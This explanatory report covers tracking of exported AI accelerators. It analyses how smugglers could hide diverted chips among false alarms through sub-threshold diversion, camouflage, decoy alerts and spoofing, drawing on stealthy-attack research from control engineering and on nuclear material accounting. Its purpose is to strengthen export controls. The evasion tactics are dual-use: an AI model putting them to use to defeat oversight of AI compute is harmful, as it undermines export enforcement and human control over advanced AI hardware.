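# How smugglers could hide diverted AI chips among false alarms

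## How chip tracking raises alerts and who answers them

An accelerator is a data-center chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train or run AI models. The most advanced AI systems need many thousands of them working together, so the US government treats the best ones as strategic goods and controls where they go. Since 2022, companies have needed a license to sell the most capable accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues those licenses and enforces the rules. New BIS rules of November 2026 also require a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which in the bureau's view "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

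Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. It often begins with a lawful sale of servers to a customer in a permitted country, and the servers, or the chips inside them, are later moved elsewhere. Diversion is hard to follow because of how accelerators reach their buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a chain in which some customers buy from the designer Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's later conduct only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, although the rules forbid them to ignore warning signs. A foreign reseller is liable too, but BIS cannot easily inspect its records. According to *US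 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Chip tracking is meant to monitor chips after they are sold. It raises an alert when a chip fails a check, either because it did not respond, seemed to be in the wrong place, did not match the inventory or showed signs of tampering. Many alerts will be false alarms with ordinary causes, such as a power cut or a mistyped serial number. Nobody can investigate every alert, so someone has to decide which ones to drop, and smugglers want the alerts about diverted chips to be dropped too.

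### Ways to check where a chip is

The method that gets the most attention is ping-based location verification. A trusted computer at a known place, called the landmark server, sends the chip a short challenge and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with its own secret key, which identifies it. Because signals have a top speed, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels roughly 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after one millisecond means the chip is within about 100 kilometers of cable from the server. Readings from several servers narrow the area further.

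Delays in real networks make the location estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish most countries, but not to tell a data center from its neighbor. Timing also can't be used to identify who is using the chip, which is a serious gap when customers rent computing power from abroad.

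A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the line is busy. A fast reply is better evidence of the chip's location, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary can manipulate reply times in either direction or take over a landmark server. To counter this, they propose a central registry that ties each chip to a site and a dense network of landmark servers near high-risk countries. None of this is expensive by industry standards. They estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rough prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip.

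The largest blind spot is the period between export and installation. A chip can answer a ping only once it is installed in a server, switched on and connected to a network, so a diversion from a ship, customs shed or warehouse leaves no trace in the ping record. Rule-makers can treat silence before installation as normal, which leaves that part of the journey unmonitored, or as a failed check, which raises an alert for every crate in lawful transit.

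On-site inspection works even when a chip is switched off. Inspectors enter the data center, compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the numbers on file, and go through the inventory database of the operator, the company that runs the data center. Visits take staff and travel, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports. A visit also shows only what is in the building that day, and people can stage it. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme of this kind. According to the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should make sure the equipment runs,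 check the stickers for tampering, and compare the people they meet with names submitted in advance.

Remote video is cheaper than sending an auditor to the site. Fixed cameras can watch the racks, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. The auditor can see labels, serial numbers and the layout of the rooms, but has to trust the feed, which is harder now that software can generate live video of a room that does not exist. Unscripted requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or open a particular server, help the auditor detect faked video, as do cameras that cryptographically sign their footage.

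Operators can also provide attestations, in which a company periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips, whether in use or in storage. This costs little but involves no measurement, so its value depends on the company's honesty and the quality of its records. Engineers also use "attestation" to mean the cryptographic step in which a chip proves its identity with its built-in key. That step cannot reveal who owns the building where the chip is located.

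In one of the two remaining methods, an enforcer demands that an owner send in randomly chosen chips at short notice, which tests possession directly. In the other, auditors trace chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits low in effectiveness because people forge documents and hide behind layers of companies.

Since each method misses something, they recommend using them in layers: continuous pings first, video at intervals, and visits for high-risk exports or cases where something looks wrong. This saves money, but it means the checks that are hardest to fool run mostly after a cheaper check has raised an alert. If an official closes that alert, those checks may never run.

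### From failed check to inspection

No mandatory tracking scheme is in operation, so this section pieces together the path of an alert from proposals, mainly Avellar and Grunewald's paper and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks on exported accelerators. In an imaginary example, a cloud company in Malaysia has 5,000 accelerators, and one Tuesday 40 of them fail to respond to a scheduled ping.

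In Avellar and Grunewald's design, the manufacturer and the operator learn of a failed check before BIS does. The chip manufacturer sets up the landmark servers, which record the results, and BIS periodically asks exporters or end users to start the pings. The operator then has a grace period to explain or repair a failed check before it must report it. Its engineers find that a rack lost power and a network switch died. By Wednesday evening, 31 of the 40 chips are responding to pings again, and 9 are not.

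Suppose the grace period runs out and the operator reports the 9 chips to BIS. An official would then triage the alert, deciding whether to investigate, delay or close it. The official would probably consider the number of chips, the customer's history, the country and any explanation from the operator. Nine chips out of 5,000 is a small case. The chips might be on failed boards waiting in a box for collection, or they might be the first of several small smuggled shipments. Private auditors could do some of this triage if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists.

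If the official opens an inquiry, BIS first asks for repair tickets, shipping papers and the inventory log, and compares serial numbers with its own files. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the license applications and export filings in those files show what a customer has received over time, not what is in the building today, and that general record-keeping rules do not require operators to keep inventory logs. Data Center Validated End Users, which have a special pre-approved status, must keep logs and report twice a year. For other operators, an inventory mismatch can raise an alert only if someone first creates a usable inventory.

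If an answer does not satisfy BIS, an auditor might direct a video walkthrough and ask to see the 9 chips, or the empty slots where they used to be. If doubts remain, inspectors travel to the site with the documents the operator has submitted, examine and photograph the hardware, and write up any discrepancies. If the case moves on to punishment, BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign firms by itself, while the Justice Department handles criminal charges and extradition.

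Each step in answering an alert takes more staff time than the last. The operator's engineers may need an hour to restart a rack, and an inspection abroad takes people away from other cases for days. For the system to work, the people handling alerts therefore have to close most of them early, relying mainly on what the operator tells them.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

A check on a chip can turn out in four ways.

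| | Chip is lawfully held | Chip has been diverted |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | False alarm | Detection |
| **No alert** | Correct pass | Missed diversion |

The false-alarm rate, in the left-hand column, is the share of checks on lawfully held chips that raise an alert. Detection probability, in the right-hand column, is the chance that a given test flags a given diversion, so a single system has many detection probabilities. For example, a ping may be very likely to expose a running chip 2,000 kilometers from its registered site, but it cannot locate a chip in a crate.

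A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose BIS tracks 100,000 accelerators and checks each one daily. Ten have been diverted, and each check has an 80% chance of flagging a diverted chip. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an average day brings about 8 detections and 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in ten is genuine. If the rate is 1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms for the same 8 detections. These numbers are invented, but whenever diverted chips are rare, most alerts are false even if the test is good.

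The usual remedy is to move the threshold, the level of anomaly above which a case is flagged or passed on for investigation. Suppose replies from a lawful data center normally take 2 milliseconds, and 4 when the network is busy. A threshold of 3 milliseconds raises an alert on every busy day. Raising it to 5 stops those alerts, but by the formula above, it also lets a chip sit up to 500 kilometers of cable from the landmark server without triggering an alert, up from 300. An official who looks only at sites with more than ten silent chips is also setting a threshold, at the triage stage, and the 9 chips in Malaysia would fall below it.

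A better test, such as one with more landmark servers or cleaner inventory records, can reduce both false alarms and missed diversions. Changing the threshold on an existing test reduces one but increases the other, and nobody can judge whether that trade is a good one without knowing how often lawful chips fail their checks.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The nearest thing to a working system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025 as a free, optional service for data-center operators. Nvidia says it now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The software collects readings on power, temperature and networking, shows operators an inventory of their chips, and can send them alerts by email or Slack, according to Converge Digest. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, as EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers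 to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Chip-level attestation works only on Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets the monitoring but not the attestation.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out GPUs, to use the previously optional Fleet Intelligence software. Martin reports that Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that products are where they should be. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gives no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for an operator that refuses, and leaves unclear whether BIS will see the data outside its audits. So for now, Fleet Intelligence alerts go to the operator, which under the new requirement may be the company BIS would want to check.

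Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and already struggles to carry out its existing checks. They expect a gap to remain even if the agency receives the full $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for it in fiscal year 2027. They favor methods that rely on exporters and private auditors and do not need a large increase in government staff. That is a sensible response to limited resources, though it moves more of the early decisions about alerts outside the government.

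The Chip Security Act would legally require chip tracking. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account.

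The bill has since become part of the bargaining over the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress reliably passes. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from late June, would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad, within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits, attestations by reliable operators, ping-based verification or anything else that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Requirements could differ by region and by company. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would supply the inventory that BIS now lacks. The final rule could require companies to report failed checks.

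The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a remote kill switch or location hardware that would physically change the chip. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they put American chips at an undue disadvantage against foreign ones and other legal powers had not solved the problem. A change in wording from the committee's March version may matter more than either limit. The March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), called for mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version calls for them to the extent consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress, so the strength of the scheme would depend on a report that the Commerce Department has not yet written.

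As of December 4, 2026, the Act was not law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had approved attaching it and two other chip bills to the defense bill the day before. Faisal describes this as the last approval the negotiators needed and cites a Bloomberg report that they could release the full text within days. The final wording may differ from the June version.

No mandatory scheme has started, so there is no alert data from one. Nobody can yet say how often lawfully held accelerators fail a location check, how many failures an operator resolves within a day, or what share of the rest BIS could pursue. Nvidia has not published such figures for the chips that Fleet Intelligence covers. Under the June timetable, a law signed at the end of 2026 would make location checks compulsory by the end of 2027, and the Commerce Department would have to give Congress its first review of how well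 they work a year later. The review would have to estimate the cost of defeating the checks at scale, but the text does not specifically require it to report a false-alarm rate.

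## What it means to hide inside a false-alarm rate

Once a chip-tracking system has run for a while, officials will know roughly how many false alarms to expect and what usually causes them. A smuggler hides inside the false-alarm rate when the alerts from diverted chips match those expectations in number and kind, so officials dismiss them as false alarms too. Engineers who protect power stations, chemical plants and other automated systems have studied a similar problem mathematically. They can state exactly when an attack is hidden and how much damage it can do, but they assume an attacker with far more control than most smugglers would have.

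### Four ways to get past a check

Suppose someone at the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example wants to divert 20 of its 5,000 accelerators. There are four ways to stop the location checks from exposing the diversion, and they are easy to confuse.

One way to hide is to keep the diversion below the threshold that triggers an alert. Location checks can allow a lot of slack for slow networks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses speed-of-light limits to locate cloud GPUs, but only to within a continent or so, because networks give test messages low priority and may send them by indirect routes. A chip could cross a border and still pass such a check.

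Camouflage means letting the alerts happen but making them look like false alarms. The 20 chips stop responding, and the operator tells officials that a power supply has failed. The tracking system flags every missing chip, as intended, but an official wrongly accepts the explanation at triage.

The operator might create decoy alerts by causing harmless failures among chips that have not moved, so that investigators run out of time before they reach the 20 that have. A later section covers this tactic.

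Spoofing means falsifying the reading, so that the record shows normal replies from the registered site while the chips are abroad. Fake satellite signals can fool a system that relies on GPS, although *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo satellites, may offer more protection. The replica servers in the Super Micro case were a physical form of spoofing. Spoofing differs from camouflage because, when it works, the check passes and there is no alert to explain away.

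Each tactic calls for a different defense. More landmark servers reduce the slack below the threshold, and better protection for a chip's secret key makes spoofing harder, but neither reveals whether a silent chip is broken or gone. Camouflage fails only if staff check the explanation, and decoys use up the time they need to do that.

### How engineers define a hidden attack

Monitoring software in a plant predicts what each sensor should read and compares the prediction with the reading that arrives. It converts the difference into a distance, z, which is large when the difference is large compared with the usual noise. For one sensor,

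z = ((observed − expected) / σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in normal operation, a measure of how far readings typically stray. With several sensors the formula becomes z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of differences and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much each one varies and how they vary together.

The detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold, α. Noise alone will sometimes push z above α, so engineers pick a false-alarm rate they can accept, A, and set α so that the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong, P(z > α), equals A. For one sensor whose noise follows a bell curve, *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives thresholds of 6.63 for a rate of 1%, 3.84 for 5%, 2.70 for 10% and 1.64 for 20%. Suppose a site's replies to pings take 2 milliseconds on average and σ is 0.5 milliseconds. A reply after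 3.2 milliseconds gives z = (1.2 / 0.5)² = 5.76, which raises an alarm at the 5% setting but not at the 1% setting.

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares two ways of avoiding detection. One, a zero-alarm attack, keeps z at or below α on every reading, so alarms stop altogether. The detector does not look for missing alarms, but a person might notice, because at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a healthy system has only about a 0.6% chance of going 100 independent readings without an alarm.

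A hidden attack keeps P(z > α) equal to A. Over 1,000 readings at the 5% setting, the attacker lets about 50 go over the threshold and holds the rest at or below it, so anyone counting alarms sees the usual number. *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which the alarm rates under attack matched the normal rates to four decimal places, at 1.08% in one experiment and 0.69% in the other.

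Hashemi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system's equations and the detector's settings, and can read and rewrite every sensor reading. The attacker can therefore replace the real noise, including noise that would have caused a false alarm, with a deviation of any size. The researchers deliberately made this assumption severe, comparing it to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. They reason that operators who are comfortable with how a system performs against this attacker will also accept how it performs against weaker ones.

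### Why hidden attacks can do more damage

The threshold limits how far a zero-alarm attack can push any one reading, but small deviations can do serious damage if they last long enough. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) simulates a chemical reactor in which an attacker falsifies the liquid-level readings by a slowly growing amount. The false readings cause the controller to raise the level, and the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins. The detector raises no alarm before the liquid passes its safety limit.

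A hidden attack can raise alarms as long as it keeps them at the usual false-alarm rate, and the readings that raise them can be any size. The detector records only whether z crossed the threshold α, so a reading just above α counts the same as one 100 times higher. Murguia and Ruths show that if operators watch only the alarms, an attacker can inject arbitrarily large false signals without changing the alarm rate.

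Hashemi and colleagues simulated a two-sensor system with a 5% false-alarm rate. In their hidden attacks, 95% of readings sat exactly at the threshold and the other 5% exceeded it by different amounts. The attack could push the system into a distinctly wider range of states only when the readings above the threshold reached 10 or 100 times its value. An operator who looked at the size of such alarms as well as their number would have good reason to investigate.

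### Tests that expose a hidden attack

A hidden attack has to preserve only the alarm rate, so engineers look for changes in other statistics. With one sensor, z averages 1 in a healthy system. An attacker who must keep that average can't push z to 50 on more than one reading in 50, because those readings alone would raise the average above 1. Murguia and Ruths use this kind of argument to restore a limit on the damage. They suggest extra detectors that track the average and spread of the differences, which would force the attacker to avoid very large values, though rare large deviations would remain possible.

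Adding up readings over time exposes small deviations that persist. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares detectors on a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the system is healthy, z averages 3, the number of sensors. The table gives the average z that a steady zero-alarm attack can maintain, calculated from the paper's thresholds.

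| What the detector examines | Average z the attack can maintain |
|---|---|
| One reading at a time | 7.81 |
| Sum of the last 4 readings | 5.26 |
| Sum of the last 50 readings | 3.59 |
| Running total that resets | 3.00 |

The longer the detector's memory, the closer the attacker has to stay to normal behavior. Smoothing the readings has a similar effect. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation in which a constant false offset raised an ordinary detector's alarm rate from 5% to 7%, a change an operator could easily overlook. With a filter that removed rapid fluctuations, the same attack produced an alarm rate of 55%. That attack was simple, though, and an attacker who knew about the filter could hide false signals among the rapid fluctuations it removes.

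The order of the readings can also reveal tampering. When z varies randomly, it switches between rising and falling about two-thirds of the time. In *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2021) built a detector that checks how often z switches and how much it jumps between consecutive readings. They tested it on a simulated ground vehicle with two attacks that evaded three existing detectors. Only the jump sizes exposed the attack that bunched the values of z together, and only the switching rate exposed the one that arranged them in a pattern. Bonczek and Bezzo also work out what an attacker would have to do to pass both checks at once, so their detector makes hiding harder but not impossible.

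A more general approach compares the whole distribution of recent readings with the distribution during normal operation. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) does this for the latest 60 readings using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, its detector flagged about 77% of the attack data in a water-treatment dataset but only 51% in a water-distribution dataset. The second dataset has only 15 attacks, three of which are smaller than one standard deviation of the normal noise.

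The same measure also limits how well any test can detect an attack. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) relies on the Chernoff–Stein lemma. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the chance that the best test misses an attack after n independent readings shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the divergence between normal and attacked readings. If D is 0.01, the formula gives a chance of about 37% after 100 readings and 0.005% after 1,000. If D is zero, the attacked readings are statistically identical to normal ones, so collecting more data doesn't help.

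Defenders can try to increase D by watermarking, in which the operator adds a secret random signal to the system's commands and checks that the readings respond to it. According to *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018), this makes it harder for an attacker to hide. Small attacks are still a problem. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, prove that their detector rarely misses an attack, but only if the attack has a certain minimum energy. Most detectors treat attacks as ordinary faults, and *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) describes designing detectors for deliberately stealthy attacks as underexplored.

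### How far the comparison holds for chips

The biggest difference is that a smuggler may be unable to falsify any readings. In the engineering model, false readings both cause the damage and conceal it, whereas a smuggler causes the damage by moving the chip.

It is especially hard to fake a ping time that makes a chip look closer than it is, because the speed of light sets a minimum. *Privacy-Preserving and Secure Spectrum Sharing for Database-Driven Cognitive Radio Networks* (2026) considers a radio device that tries to beat this minimum by guessing the challenge and answering early, but a random guess is right only half the time for each bit. If the check has many rounds and tolerates few errors, the chance of success is negligible. Through ordinary fiber, a ping between a landmark server and a chip 2,000 kilometers of cable away takes at least 20 milliseconds round trip. Avellar and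 Grunewald warn that private high-speed lines can make a chip seem to be somewhere else, but these lines only remove delays the verifier expected beyond the physical minimum. A threshold set close to that minimum therefore limits how much closer they can make a chip appear.

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key or captured a landmark server could escape this limit. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a national government could probably defeat the security of current chips. A smuggler with that ability would have little need to hide among false alarms, because the faked replies would pass as genuine. The lack of alarms might then be a clue, so a site whose chips never miss a ping would deserve further checks, although good maintenance could also explain the perfect record.

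A smuggler who doesn't control the readings can't cancel genuine false alarms to make room for new ones. If the Malaysian company's 5,000 chips normally produce 50 false alarms per round of checks and 20 diverted chips stop responding, the total rises to about 70. An exact hidden attack is therefore impossible unless the number of genuine false alarms falls, for example because the operator maintains its equipment better than usual.

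Officials can notice the increase only if they know what is normal. Kreso and colleagues could calibrate their detector on attack-free data, with 7 days from one water system and 14 from the other. Chips have no such baseline yet, and the companies that supply the data for one might already be diverting hardware. The bell-curve formula is a poor substitute for data. *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that data from two real vehicles contained many more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and the same may well be true of delays on busy networks.

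A diverted chip also stays missing. In a hidden attack, z drops back below the threshold after each permitted alarm, but a chip in a smuggler's data center can fail every later check. If lawful chips failed 1% of checks at random, one would fail five particular checks in a row only once in 10 billion times. But a broken chip also keeps failing until someone repairs or replaces it, so a long run of failures rules out brief network trouble but not a breakdown. Breakdowns that require a new chip seem uncommon. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Tests that add up failures over time should therefore work well for chips, because the smuggler would need an excuse that explains a lasting absence. The next section calculates how many chips such excuses could cover.

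Each chip alert also belongs to a particular serial number and secret key, whereas alarms in the engineering model are interchangeable. In that model, the alarm rate is the same whichever 50 of 1,000 readings cross the threshold. With chips, a smuggler can't spread 20 permanent absences across 5,000 chips to make each look like an occasional fault. Officials can also ask for a specific chip, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS needs a reliable way to identify chips sent in this way, since smugglers can move a serial number to another chip or put it on a replica. Avellar and Grunewald consider it stronger to screen chips by serial number and then power them on to confirm their identity cryptographically.

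The finding that a permitted alarm has no upper limit applies only partly to chips. A chip that stops responding looks the same in the ping record whether it is in a repair box or 5,000 kilometers away. But if every chip has its own alert, each alert that officials excuse can hide at most one missing chip. The danger is greater if the system groups alerts. If one "site offline" alert covers 5,000 chips, closing it could excuse up to 5,000 missing chips, and officials could not tell how many by counting alerts. Rules that merge alerts to reduce noise can therefore bring back much of the problem that Murguia and Ruths describe, unless officials also track how many chips each alert covers.

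Chip checks produce much less data than plant sensors do, which limits the subtler statistical tests. Bonczek and Bezzo simulated a vehicle that supplied 100 readings a second, and the first attack lasted 20,000 readings. A chip that answers one ping a day would take about 55 years to produce that many. A pool of 5,000 chips would produce them in four days, but 20 diverted chips would make up only 0.4% of the pool and could easily go unnoticed. For small diversions, following each chip's record is likely to be more useful than looking for odd patterns across the site.

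The engineering models also leave out investigators, so an alarm does the attacker no harm as long as the overall rate looks normal. For a smuggler, each alert about a diverted chip carries some risk that an official will ask to see it. That risk disappears if officials automatically close every alert of a familiar type and the smuggler knows which types those are. Engineers assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, which is fairly realistic here because operators see their own alerts and would probably know the length of any grace period. Officials could still keep some thresholds unpredictable.

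## How many chips normal losses could conceal

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. When staff take stock at the end of the year, the amount of plutonium they measure doesn't match the amount in their records. Most of the gap comes from imperfect instruments and material stuck inside the equipment, but theft could explain part of it.

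### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, calls the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF should be zero at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors count whole fuel assemblies. At a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, measurement errors produce some MUF even if nobody has taken anything.

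Inspectors therefore need a threshold. If σ is the standard deviation of MUF when nothing is missing, a threshold of 1.645σ produces false alarms 5% of the time. For inspectors to catch a diversion 95% of the time, it has to be another 1.645σ larger than the threshold. The smallest loss they can expect to detect is therefore

E = 3.29 × δ × A

where A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories and δ is the measurement error as a fraction of that amount.

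Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for the large Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With one inventory a year and a measurement error of 1%, the IAEA's standard expectation at the time, this formula gives an E of 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's goal is to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. The estimate implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho each year, so a thief who took 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

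A thief can hide more at a larger plant. At a plant one-tenth the size of Rokkasho, the same 1% error gives an E of about 25 kilograms. Independent errors in separate measurements partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the amount measured. But an instrument that reads 1% high does so on every batch, so taking more readings doesn't reduce the error. Both kinds of error have counterparts in chip tracking.

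A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, shows how hard it can be to resolve a gap. Powder stuck to the equipment after the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of a bomb's worth. It asked the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which staff handled the plutonium, and the operator refused. After an advocacy group made the dispute public, the operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kilograms. Stuck powder apparently accounted for most of the gap, but inspectors could not confirm that while the powder was still in the equipment.

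How easily a diversion can be detected depends on its speed as well as its size. In an abrupt diversion, someone removes a large amount between two inventories. More frequent inventories help catch this, because less plutonium passes through in each period. With monthly inventories at Rokkasho and the same 1% error, E falls to about 20 kilograms. In a slow diversion, someone removes a little at a time. A thief who took 3 kilograms a month would have 36 after a year, though each month's MUF could look normal.

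A steady loss can go unnoticed for months. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the facility, and staff noticed the discrepancy only after eight months. Nobody was trying to hide the loss, and the operator had earlier described its near-real-time accounting system as fully operational. Lyman uses such cases to argue for stricter accounting. The IAEA also relies on cameras and seals, which may reveal a loss too small to show up in the accounts.

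### How often accelerators fail for good

For accounting purposes, a chip is more like a fuel assembly than like plutonium powder, because it has a serial number and inspectors can count it without measurement error. They may know exactly how many chips are missing, but not why. Permanent failure is a convenient excuse for a smuggler because it would explain why a chip never answers another ping.

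The 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier comes from data in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced 4 of Delta's 448 A100 chips in 895 days because they would not start, and 2 of its 608 newer H100 chips in 146 days because of memory faults. That is 6 replacements in about 1,340 chip-years, or 0.45% a year.

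Six failures are very few to base a national tracking system on. Standard statistical methods put the true annual failure rate between about 0.16% and 0.97%, so a fleet of 10,000 chips could lose from 16 to 97 a year. The H100s failed at more than twice the rate of the A100s, but that difference depends on two chips.

The published figures for larger fleets cover failures in general, which are much more common than replacements. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, GPU faults interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days and memory faults another 72 times, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Only three interruptions of any kind needed significant manual work, so probably few of these faults required a new chip straight away. Hoffman and Smith (2026), both Nvidia engineers, remark in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*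 that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. That rate is an illustration, not a measurement.

| Fleet | Events | Yearly rate per chip | Yearly number for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | 4 replacements | 0.36% | 36 |
| Delta, H100s | 2 replacements | 0.82% | 82 |
| Delta, both types | 6 replacements | 0.45% | 45 |
| Hoffman and Smith's illustration | Failures of any kind | 3.65% | 365 |
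| Llama 3 training | 220 interruptions | 9.1% | About 910 |

The number of chips a smuggler could hide varies twentyfold depending on which events officials count as possible losses. If they treated every interruption as a possible permanent loss, a smuggler would be able to hide hundreds of chips.

Anecdotes about how long chips last don't establish how many are normally lost. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites a commenter whose university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. He also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Both could be true, since a company can replace a faulty chip and keep the server.

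Large operators have better data. Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). This rate is close to the number officials need, and officials could require operators to report it.

One company's rate might still be a poor guide to another's. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) compared 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers and found that the rate of uncorrectable memory errors was more than 2,500 times higher in one than in another. Delta, the source of the 0.45% figure, was the most reliable of the three. Most memory errors do not lead to a replacement, so replacement rates probably vary much less, but assuming that Delta is typical would be risky.

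### What one year's losses can hide

If the true rate is 0.45%, a fleet of 10,000 chips should lose an average of 45 a year. If each chip fails independently and at a constant rate, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, or about 6.7. Officials investigate when an operator reports 57 or more losses, the lowest cutoff that keeps the false-alarm rate under 5%. The table shows how often they would catch a smuggler who reports diverted chips as failures on top of the genuine ones.

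| Diverted chips | Chance of more than 56 losses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 30 | Over 99% |

A smuggler could therefore take a handful of chips with little risk, but not several dozen. Larger fleets can hide more missing chips. Officials would catch a diversion 95% of the time if it involved about 23 chips in a fleet of 10,000, or about 71 in a fleet of 100,000. The number only triples when the fleet grows tenfold because independent failures partly average out.

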